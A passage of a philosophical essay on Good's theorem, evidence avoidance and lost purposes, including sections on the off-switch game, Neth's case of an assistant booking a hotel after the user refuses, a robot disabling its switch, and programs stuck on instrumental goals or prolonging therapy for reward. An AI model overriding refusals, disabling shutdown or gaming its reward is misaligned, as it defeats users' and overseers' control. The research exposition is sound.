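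Kate and Amelia can judge one end by the others because they have several. Bostrom's machine wants only to count grains of sand, so it has no other end by which to judge that one. It could obey the wide-scope rule by giving up counting, but nothing it cares about would give it a reason to. The claim that it ought to want something else requires a standard like those Parfit and Korsgaard defend, which applies to an agent whatever it wants.

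## When more information or more thought leaves an agent worse off

Good's theorem implies that an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts, whether it discovered its ends by reflection or chose them. But the theorem has conditions, and when they fail, ignorance sometimes serves the agent's ends better. In other cases the agent avoids evidence only because of its decision rule, and critics count this against the rule.

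The stopping rules for reflection already account for the time, money or effort that getting information can take. The cases below involve information that takes none of these.

### When looking changes more than the agent's beliefs

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone choosing whether to read a crime novel or a biography, who could first read a summary of the novel's plot. Say the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know who the murderer is and 3 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. If she chooses now, she will read the novel and get 10. If she reads the summary first, she will pick the biography and get 6.

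The natural reply is that the summary isn't free, because it spoils the novel. A reader of Schwarz's post suggested instead that reading a novel in suspense and reading it knowing the ending are different acts, so the summary takes away one of the agent's options. Either way, the case breaks a condition of the theorem, so the proof still stands. Schwarz thinks the problem is more general, though. The agent's enjoyment depends on her not knowing who did it, whether it was the butler or the vicar. Anyone who learns a fact also learns that they know it, and Good's proof leaves this out. The omission seldom matters. A bet on a horse, for example, pays the same whether or not the bettor has heard the forecast.

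Looking can also be evidence about the very thing the agent is unsure of. In another of Schwarz's cases, you may take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes:

| | She predicted that you would look | She predicted that you would not |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | $1 | $0 |
| White box | $0 | $2 |

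You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth 1/2 × $2 = $1, rather than the black box, which is worth 1/2 × $1 = 50 cents. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted you would, and you will take the black box. By your present probabilities that is the worse choice, so you should not look through the window, whatever the weather is.

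This calculation uses *causal decision theory*, which rates an act by what it would cause. Looking can't change what is in the boxes. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by the outcome one would expect if one learned that one had done it. If the predictor is nearly always right, someone who looks should expect about $1 and someone who doesn't, about $2. Not looking is therefore the better choice under both theories.

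In a subtler case from Schwarz, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. A friend offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you ignore the offer, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read the note, you will take the box it names, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. Good's proof assumes that an agent who has looked at the evidence can still do what it would have done without it. You can't do that after reading the note, because you don't know which box you would have taken.

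Information can leave an agent worse off because of how other people respond to her having it. Suppose Clara is selling a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. A genuine one is worth $100 to her and $120 to the buyer, while a copy is worth nothing to her and $20 to him. If neither knows which it is, the painting is worth $50 to her and $70 to him, and they might agree on $60. Suppose instead that Clara asks an expert, who tells her the truth. The buyer finds out that she asked, but she can't prove to him what the expert said. He will realise that she would refuse $60 for a genuine painting, so anything she sells at that price must be a copy. He won't pay $100 either, because she would sell him a copy at that price too. Only a copy will sell, and if they split the gain evenly, it will go for $10. Clara will have a painting worth $100 half the time and $10 the other half,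 an average of $55, which is $5 less than if she had not asked.

If she could ask without the buyer suspecting it, she would keep a genuine painting and sell a copy for $60, which would be worth $80 to her on average. So the knowledge itself would help her, and she loses only because the buyer knows she has it.

### When an agent doubts how it will respond

Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalization. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. Whether you will update correctly is an empirical question, and a stroke, a drug or an ordinary fallacy could prevent it. Even someone who has never made such a mistake has no good reason to rule one out.

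In his first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice, and she can bet on the second toss. A winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet costs $2, so either bet has an expected value of −$1/2 and she would rather not bet. She can watch the first toss before deciding. It has no bearing on the second, but she thinks there is a probability ε that watching it will lead her to commit the gambler's fallacy. If she does, she will be 90% sure of tails after seeing heads, for example, and will bet on it. Watching the first toss therefore has an expected value of −$ε/2, because it can't improve her decision and might lead her to make a bad bet.

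In his second example, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is useful. Whichever side comes up first, Ann now thinks it has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. She can make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large bet, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she watches the first toss and updates correctly, she will make the small bet on the side that came up, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But she thinks that with probability ε she will overreact and become, say, 95% sure of that side. She would then make the large bet, which by her present lights is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2. (Neth has her become 90% sure, but at exactly that figure the two bets look equally good to her.) The value of watching is:

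(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. Ann should look away if she thinks she has a one in five chance of overreacting, and watch if she thinks the chance is one in a hundred.

Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, makes free evidence harmful for some possible set of options, and that doubt never makes evidence more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's errors have no systematic connection with which action is best. He thinks this explains some sensible habits. Teachers mark essays without looking at the names because they might read too much into a student's last grade. Investors avoid checking their shares every day because they might mistake a small fluctuation for a trend. People refuse to listen to a manipulative acquaintance, even one who only tells the truth.

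Neth argues that Ann's doubt about herself is rational, because all her friends have committed the fallacy and she has no reason to think she is different, though she may never commit it. This is a reply to the objection that Ann expects to be irrational, so her case is no guide to what a rational agent should do. Like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, she is protecting her present aims from a later self she has reason to distrust. Following expected utility theory leads her to the right choice, so her case is no objection to the theory.

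The same doubt applies to thinking. When Skyrms extended the theorem to deliberation, he assumed that the agent trusts its own deliberation. Someone who knows that he can talk himself into almost anything if he deliberates long enough doesn't have that trust, and he may do better to decide early.

### When the decision rule may be at fault

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Schwarz adds an offer to look inside the closed box before you choose, and the predictor took this offer into account. Anyone who looks will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the closed box contains, so the predictor will expect a person who looks to take both and will leave the closed box empty. According to evidential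 decision theory, you should therefore decline the offer and take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes whether or not you look, so looking is useless but harmless.

A critic of evidential decision theory can say that avoiding looking into a box whose contents are already settled is absurd, but a defender can reply that the people who refuse to look become millionaires.

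Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argued that gathering evidence can be instrumentally irrational when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely gains. She has developed a decision theory on which a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent values an option by starting from its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability p of getting at least that much. In Buchak's theory it is r(p), where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of $10 is worth (1/2)² × $10 = $2.50.

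Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use this function in a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent holds one ticket, doesn't know which, and chooses between two ways of paying out:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Safe is worth $1,000. Risky has a 99% chance of paying at least $1,000 and a 10% chance of paying $1,000 more than that, so it is worth:

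0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 980.10 + 10 = $990.10

The agent prefers Safe. Suppose she can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. If it is, Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, so she will switch. Finding out first therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing Risky, and she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it. An agent who maximised expected dollars would choose Risky from the start, so the information would make no difference to him.

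Many people prefer Safe to Risky but would choose Risky if tickets 12–100 paid nothing on either option. These are known as the Allais preferences. Expected utility theory forbids them because it treats a change that affects both options equally as irrelevant. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that an agent following any theory that permits these preferences will sometimes avoid free evidence, provided that the agent foresees its later choices and plans around them.

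This looks like a weakness of such theories, since a bookmaker could charge the agent for keeping her in ignorance. Ahmed and Salow report several replies in *Don't Look Now*. One is that no bookmaker knows people's preferences that well, and people could avoid one who did. Another is that the agent doesn't really throw money away, because she would have switched from Safe if she had heard the answer. A third is that she should stick to her original plan after hearing the answer, so that hearing it does no harm. But she would then be following a plan she no longer prefers.

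Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might still be *epistemically* irrational, even when it serves the agent's practical ends. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if it is rational to be cautious in pursuing money, it should also be rational to be cautious in pursuing accurate beliefs, and that a cautious agent can then have an epistemic reason to avoid evidence. Oddie's result that evidence never lowers expected accuracy doesn't rule this out, because such an agent isn't trying to maximise expected accuracy. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to reject this kind of caution or accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable.

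Agents who lack definite probabilities can face the same problem. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of your sight, and you can make a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Its expected value is $1, so you would take it. You also have no idea whether a certain company made a profit last year, and your probability that it did is the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than a single number. A friend who knows both facts offers to tell you only whether "heads" and "profit" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if the company made a profit, so your probability of heads also spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. It spreads in the same way if they don't match. If you judge a bet by the least favourable probability in the range, you will now refuse this one, whichever answer your friend gave.

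In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities if they follow any of the plausible decision theories for such agents. They prefer theories that permit these agents to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it. The coin example is a fairly strong objection to judging bets by the least favourable probability, since your friend has told you nothing that makes heads seem less likely than before.

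### When the possible observations overlap

Good also assumed that the things an agent might learn exclude one another, like the answers to a single question. Ahmed and Salow give a case in which they overlap. A clock with no markings has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions that we can number from 0 to 59. At a glance, you can place the hand only to within one step. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and if it points to 52, that it is at 51, 52 or 53. For 60 cents you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even.

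Without looking, you think each ticket is worth 50 cents, so you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves open two even positions and one odd one. The "even" ticket then seems worth 67 cents, so you buy it for 60 cents and lose, because 53 is odd. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you are certain to lose 60 cents if you look.

One objection is that you could notice yourself wanting the "even" ticket and conclude that the number must be odd. Ahmed and Salow reply with a variant in which you see the hand for slightly longer when the number is odd. In that case you learn the hand's exact position, but you can't tell that you had the extra time. You will want the "odd" ticket wherever the hand points, so you can't infer the number from wanting it. Half the time you gain 40 cents and half the time you lose 60, for an average loss of 10 cents.

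One could also object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Someone who knew that her evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that this may be right but say it is far from obvious, whereas the advice to look first was supposed to be a platitude. Their example also works only if, after a glance, you give each of the neighbouring positions more than a one in four chance. If you were 80% sure of 53, you would buy the right ticket. And the harm depends on someone offering bets that fit the limits of your eyesight. For catching a train, knowing the time to within a minute is much better than not knowing it.

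### An agent that learns its goals from someone else

Some AI researchers have tried to use the value of information to make machines safer, so the exceptions matter in their work too. A robot that is certain of its goal usually has reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to give a particular person what she wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

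*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) takes a numerical example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than booking at once because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

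If Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, though it gains much less by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human approves exactly those actions that are not bad for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem on the value of information, because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good for her.

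People are not always such good judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show him a big red off switch. When the human sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot's beliefs about the action's utility U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of utility U go ahead, and π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U, so the average E[π′(U)] is high if her approval closely matches what is good for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and she judges well, and less if it is confident that its guess is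 right.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless, so designers can't solve the problem that way. In the paper's calculations, the robot does the most good when its uncertainty is no greater than its evidence warrants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

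Neth argues that this is not enough, because an AI agent might not value learning. Its designers might want it to be cautious in the way Buchak describes, or to use imprecise probabilities when it has little evidence. It might also have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditionalization can require an impractical amount of computation even for a powerful machine.

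His other argument applies even to a robot that meets all of Good's conditions. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. In the case where Rob is more confident, asking is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is still worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob would want to book even if it had asked and heard a refusal. It would think there was an 84% chance that Alice really didn't want the hotel, but booking would cost her only 5 on average if she didn't want it and gain her 45 if she did.

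This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies only that Rob can't expect to lose by hearing Alice's answer and then doing what it thinks best. The theorem doesn't cover deferring to her, which means doing what she says. Rob therefore has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it may have reason not to follow it.

How easily deference fails depends on how confident Rob is and what kind of mistakes Alice makes. In Russell's original example, where Rob is less confident, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, where ε is the probability that Alice's answer is misleading, so Rob should ask unless ε is above 31%. Neth also makes Alice as likely to give the wrong answer when the hotel is worth 90 to her as when it is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and deferring can remain worthwhile despite more mistakes of that kind. But Neth can construct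 a similar example for any probability of error above zero by making Rob more confident.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken about what she wants, or when a mistake would matter little, provided Rob's initial probabilities are sensible. But the game was attractive because designers seemed not to need an accurate account of what people want. If answers can mislead, designers need to give the robot accurate initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs could be as confident as Rob about an irreversible plan, such as one that stops climate change but turns the sky orange. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that if the robot can learn what a person wants in some other way, it may have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

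### Where the argument still holds

Schwarz also tries to repair Good's proof. His version requires that the possible answers don't overlap and that the agent is sure of its own rationality. It also requires that looking doesn't affect how likely each answer is, and that, given an answer, each action has the same prospects whether or not the agent knows that answer. On causal decision theory, the proof must also exclude cases like the psychologist's boxes, where an agent that doesn't look gets more than it could expect from any particular option.

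An agent will rarely meet all of these conditions exactly, but looking can still be worthwhile. In Ann's second example, watching the first toss was worthwhile as long as the chance of overreacting was below one in seven. An agent with doubts like hers has to weigh the expected gain from looking against the chance that it will misuse what it learns and the harm that would do. If a mistake could be disastrous, even a small chance of one may be reason enough not to look.

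Most of these exceptions have little to do with the agent's terminal values. The reader of crime novels is better off ignorant because she values suspense, but Ann and Clara would lose money by learning, no matter what they wanted the money for. So the argument that learning serves any terminal value needs qualifying mainly to account for the agent's circumstances, reliability and attitude to risk.

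Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle that avoids most of the difficulties. They say that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose you must bet on heads or tails and can make your bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. You now have four plans, including betting on heads whatever the weather and betting on tails whatever the weather. Since those two are your original options, the best of the four plans can't be worse than the better of the two. This reasoning doesn't require expected utility theory, only that you rank your options consistently.

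An agent can make an action depend on an answer without learning the answer. Ann could ask a friend to watch the first toss and make the small bet on whichever side came up. She would expect to gain a third of a dollar and have no chance to overreact. The holder of the lottery ticket could choose Safe whatever her number turned out to be. Rob, too, would do best by its own standards to make the booking depend on Alice's answer in whatever way it liked, including by booking the hotel when she says no.

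## When an agent's methods do not serve its ends

Ann and Rob choose carefully and only have trouble deciding whether to look or ask first. But most people who fail to get what they want fail because their methods don't work. The simplest cause is a false belief, like the brother's belief that penicillin is dangerous. He will change his mind as soon as a doctor convinces him it would help his sister.

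Other people believe nothing false but have never looked for a better method. Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, discusses another writer's example of a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thinks the man's failure, like an eight-year-old's failure on a calculus test, can be explained without a secret fear of success. Most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong, and most things a person could do to pursue a goal achieve very little, so people fail unless something steers them towards the few methods that work.

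Salamon lists what such steering would involve. People would ask what they are trying to achieve and how they would know if they had achieved it. They would be curious about anything that might help, try unfamiliar methods, track the results, and put most of their remaining effort into whatever worked best. They would also check that they really want the goal. In her view, people do none of this automatically. They remember the goal and do something that feels connected with it. Some train for years to get a well-paid job without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and some type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course. If a course takes twenty hours and saves ten minutes a day, the typist recovers the time in 120 days, so she has good reason to take it, whatever she is typing.

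Salamon's explanation is that people can follow an argument in words, but habits and urges drive most of their behaviour, and the argument doesn't change the urges. Someone may know that exercise would further her goals and still feel no more inclined to do it. This fits common experience, though Salamon supports it with examples rather than measurements.

Some of these examples could have another explanation. A follow-up post, *Humans are not automatically strategic — “inner work” edition* (2026), asks why someone who says he wants to get fit sticks to activities that are fun and sociable. He may be bad at getting fit, or he may mostly want fun and company and be doing well at getting them. To find out which, one could offer him a class that is just as enjoyable and much better exercise. If he is keen to switch, he does want to be fit and hadn't looked for a better way, but if he doesn't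 care, he only said he wanted to be fit.

### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

A means can also serve its end at first and then stop serving it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Lost Purposes*, thinks people rarely continue with such a means when they devised the plan themselves. Someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate doesn't keep opening and slamming his car door after learning that the shop has none. Yudkowsky thinks organisations make this mistake constantly. For example, one Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and another reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. The officials above them didn't look closely, because they wanted to report success too.

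Yudkowsky's explanation is that an organisation can reward only what it can measure now, which is usually some intermediate event. A man paid every time he opened a car door would have no reason to care whether the driver reached the supermarket, let alone whether anyone enjoyed the chocolate. The same thing happens at many points in schooling. Politicians want to look active before the next election, officials want progress they can report this year, and textbook committees compare books by how many subjects they cover. Children are affected most, but they can't vote or sit on the committees.

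The people in these examples may be choosing their means very well. A factory manager who wants his bonus gets it by making tiny shoes, and he would gain nothing by making better ones. The planner's method is poor if he set the quota because he wanted people to have warm feet. He would have reason to change the quota if he found out about the shoes, so the manager has reason to hide them from him. *Subgoal Stomp*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, describes a milder case, in which employees flawlessly carry out the goals their manager gave them but she still doesn't get the high-quality software she wanted.

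Individuals sometimes lose track of their own purposes. *Subsuming Purpose, Part II* describes its writer's experience of a strategy game in which he wanted to protect the peace he had established, not conquer the map. He attacked countries that had never threatened him directly, because they held good positions and might one day threaten that peace. He met the game's conditions for victory, and realised only when he read the ending that he had failed at what he set out to do. Each attack had seemed a sensible step, and he had stopped asking what the steps were for. This one anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that it can happen to a person acting without a bureaucracy.

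Yudkowsky allows another exception for methods people learn from someone else. A swordsman who learned from a teacher when to parry may not know what the parry is meant to achieve, so he won't notice when it is useless. The exception probably covers much of what people do, since few of them invented their own ways of studying, working or keeping fit.

### Measures that take over

Much of what people want is too vague to guide them from day to day, so they need simple measures. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes what can happen when they rely on one. A relative of Nguyen's went on a European holiday with two old friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. The step count was clearer than anything they had to weigh against it, and Nguyen guesses that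 they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

Nguyen defines *value capture* by three conditions:

- An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet worked out.
- The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present it with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified one or a number.
- This version, exactly as given, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area.

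People may agree to this, since many buy a Fitbit for the extra motivation. It can also happen to groups. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it issued a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, even though no concrete reward depended on it.

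Using a number as a guide isn't value capture. Nguyen might count his steps because he wants to feel good in his body and lose the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. If he asks after a few months whether he feels better, and keeps, changes or drops the step count accordingly, it remains a means. Similarly, someone who wants to work on immigration reform may look for a highly ranked law school because it would give her influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better.

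Nguyen distinguishes *wholesale capture*, where a person comes to describe her values differently, from *application capture*, where she describes them as before but judges her success by the measure. For example, an academic may always say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and write more articles like the ones that scored well. The measure then effectively determines what she does. Her method serves her values poorly, and by those values she should change it if a colleague shows her that her most cited articles explain the least. Someone who took up the same career for joy and now wants only money from it would have no reason to be troubled by the colleague's remark.

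Nguyen's own case looks like application capture. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he began judging his work by journal rankings because everyone around him talked that way. He became so bored with his writing that he nearly left philosophy, and then he ignored the rankings and followed his curiosity. His boredom suggests that he had wanted something else all along, although it could also mean that he had wanted a high rank for a time and then lost interest.

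In other cases, the person had no settled value to begin with. Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The schools had no national ranking until *US News & World Report* created one. Before that, applicants read about the schools' different missions, visited them and talked to people, and many had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions the study examined relied mainly on them. Some had a practical reason, because employers also look at rankings, but a majority seemed to care about the rankings directly. An applicant who has never asked what he wants from law school has adopted a ready-made end rather than pursued a deeper one badly. In Nguyen's view, he has lost the chance to work out an end that suits him.

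### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of a means that turns into an end. In "Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible", the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he observed that money is originally no more desirable than any heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it will buy. But because they associate it with those things, they may come to want it intensely for itself, like a miser who would rather have money than spend it.

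Mill believed that happiness is the only thing people ultimately want, so the miser, who seems to want money for itself, was a problem for his view. He answered that money had become part of the miser's happiness, just as virtue becomes part of the happiness of people who love it. One can object that coins are not part of anyone's feelings, and that the miser's happiness comes from knowing he has them. If so, he may still want money only as a means to that pleasure. To find out, one could offer him a pill that would make him believe for the rest of his life that he was rich, while all his money went to his nephew. If he refuses, he wants the money and not just the belief.

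In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport generalized this kind of change into a principle he called the *functional autonomy* of motives. He thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones but don't depend on them. In one of his examples, a man comes to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Allport's principle describes such changes well, but it doesn't explain why they happen to some means and not others, such as why the banker longs for the sea but probably not for the forms he used to fill in at the harbour office.

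Such a change may be good or bad by the standards of the earlier end. Kate came to care about surgery for its own sake, which was what she had hoped for when looking for a career. Suppose the miser started saving at twenty so that he could live in comfort, and at sixty he sits in an unheated room to save money on coal. His younger self would be appalled, but if he now wants money more than warmth, his method is effective.

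An agent with poor means therefore has reason, given its own ends, to improve those means, while an agent whose means has become an end has no such reason. The typist should take the course and the planner should change his quota, but the fact that the miser's savings no longer make him comfortable doesn't give him a reason to spend them. Saving may still harm his other ends. If he wants to see his grandchildren and they won't visit such a cold house, he has some reason to buy coal, but it comes from wanting to see them and not from the comfort he once wanted.

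### Where the broken-link test fails

The broken-link test can often distinguish the two. Suppose two women each began walking 10,000 steps a day for their health, and a doctor tells them that walking is doing them no good but swimming would. One switches to swimming, so walking was a means for her. The other keeps walking because she has reached her target 900 days in a row and says she can't bear to stop. For her, the number of steps seems to have become an end.

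A third woman hears the same news and says that she cares only about her health, but she also keeps walking. The reason may be habit, disbelief, or that she has never connected her morning walks with what she says she wants. If Salamon is right about habits, waiting may not reveal the reason, so it would also help to make the change easy, for example by having a friend drive her to the pool every morning for two months. If she then never thinks about her steps, she was walking out of habit.

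The test can also give different answers for an organisation and its members. The shoe factory's managers make shoes to earn bonuses, and would stop at once if the ministry stopped paying for them. But they will go on making tiny shoes even after learning that nobody can wear them, which could suggest that the factory values shoes for their own sake. Nobody in the factory does, so asking what "the factory" ultimately wants is misleading unless one says whose wants one means.

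The case is harder when one agent sets another's goals, because the same thing can be a means for the first agent and an end for the second.

### A program that stops at the means

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do, using the three-state example mentioned earlier. They call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and the person's true rewards for being in them are 0, −1 and M. At each step the program chooses to move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal. It can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state at the next step.

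Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. In each round, a program that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A round therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the program averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any program can do. The worst program goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

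Now suppose that the designer, who wants to encourage the program, gives it a reward of 1 for being at the instrumental goal and leaves the other rewards alone:

| | True reward per step | Program's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The program will stay at the instrumental goal, which is the worst thing it could do for the person. The terminal goal still gives twenty times as much reward per visit, but going there means spending about 100 steps in the common state before the program can get any reward again.

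The result depends on how hard it is to get back. In one illustration, the paper sets ε to 1/15. A round then takes only 17 steps, so the program averages a reward of 21/17, or about 1.24, per step by always moving. Staying would give it only 1, so it moves, as the designer intended. It would get stuck only if the instrumental goal gave a reward of more than 1.25.

Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as a mixture of reward and value. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value function, which takes account of the future rewards that a state makes possible. The program's reward r̂ conflates them if

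c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the rewards, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation.

With ε at 1/100, the values of the three states, measured from the common state, are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. The instrumental goal's value is almost as high as the terminal goal's because a program that has reached it has done nearly all the waiting. Mixing 90% reward with 10% value gives about 0, 1 and 20, which are the rewards that made the program stay. Just over 6% value is enough to make it stay, or about 13% with ε at 1/15.

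Their Theorem 1 is the general result mentioned earlier, that even slight conflation makes the program stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. For any minimum degree of conflation, the proof requires ε to be below a third of that minimum and M to be above 9 divided by the square of that minimum. If the minimum is 10%, M must be above 900, but the example above shows that the program can stay at the instrumental goal when M is only 20.

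### Learning rewards from choices

Designers might try to avoid this mistake by having a program learn its rewards from a person's choices. In a common method, described by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, a person sees two short pieces of behaviour and picks the one she prefers. The program then looks for rewards that would explain her choices, on the assumption that she tends to pick the piece with more reward. But someone like Alice, who eats vegetables for her health, also considers what her choice will lead to. Marklund and colleagues model this by supposing that she judges each piece by the total of its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends.

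Their Theorem 2 covers comparisons between two single steps from the same starting state. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others, and the program has unlimited data, the reward it learns equals the person's value function plus a constant. The program treats differences in value between states as differences in reward, so it treats whatever is valuable as a means as equally valuable as an end, and more data of this kind doesn't correct the error.

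In the three-state example, the program would learn rewards of about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying at the instrumental goal would then pay 18.6 per step, and always moving would pay about 0.38. Theorem 3 says that whatever ε is, a program that learns in this way will end up with a true average of −1 as long as

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

When ε is 1/100, the right-hand side is about 1.01, so the program fails even when the terminal goal is worth only slightly more than what is lost in reaching it. If the person compares longer pieces of behaviour, the program learns a mix of reward and value rather than value alone, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too.

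Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They expect similar trouble wherever a program can rarely return to high-reward states but can often return to a state with high value and a reward well below average. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

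Video games provide some evidence that the problem is real. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs on Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach the key that completes the level. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it kept receiving reward, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In *Private Eye*, another program walked back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this was partly the same fault, but that the program had probably also learned a reward for almost catching him.

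Their more practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer and longer. An AI that learned its rewards from professional transcripts might value each short abstention for its own sake. A cured patient would stop coming, so the program could earn more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions forever. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the program might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

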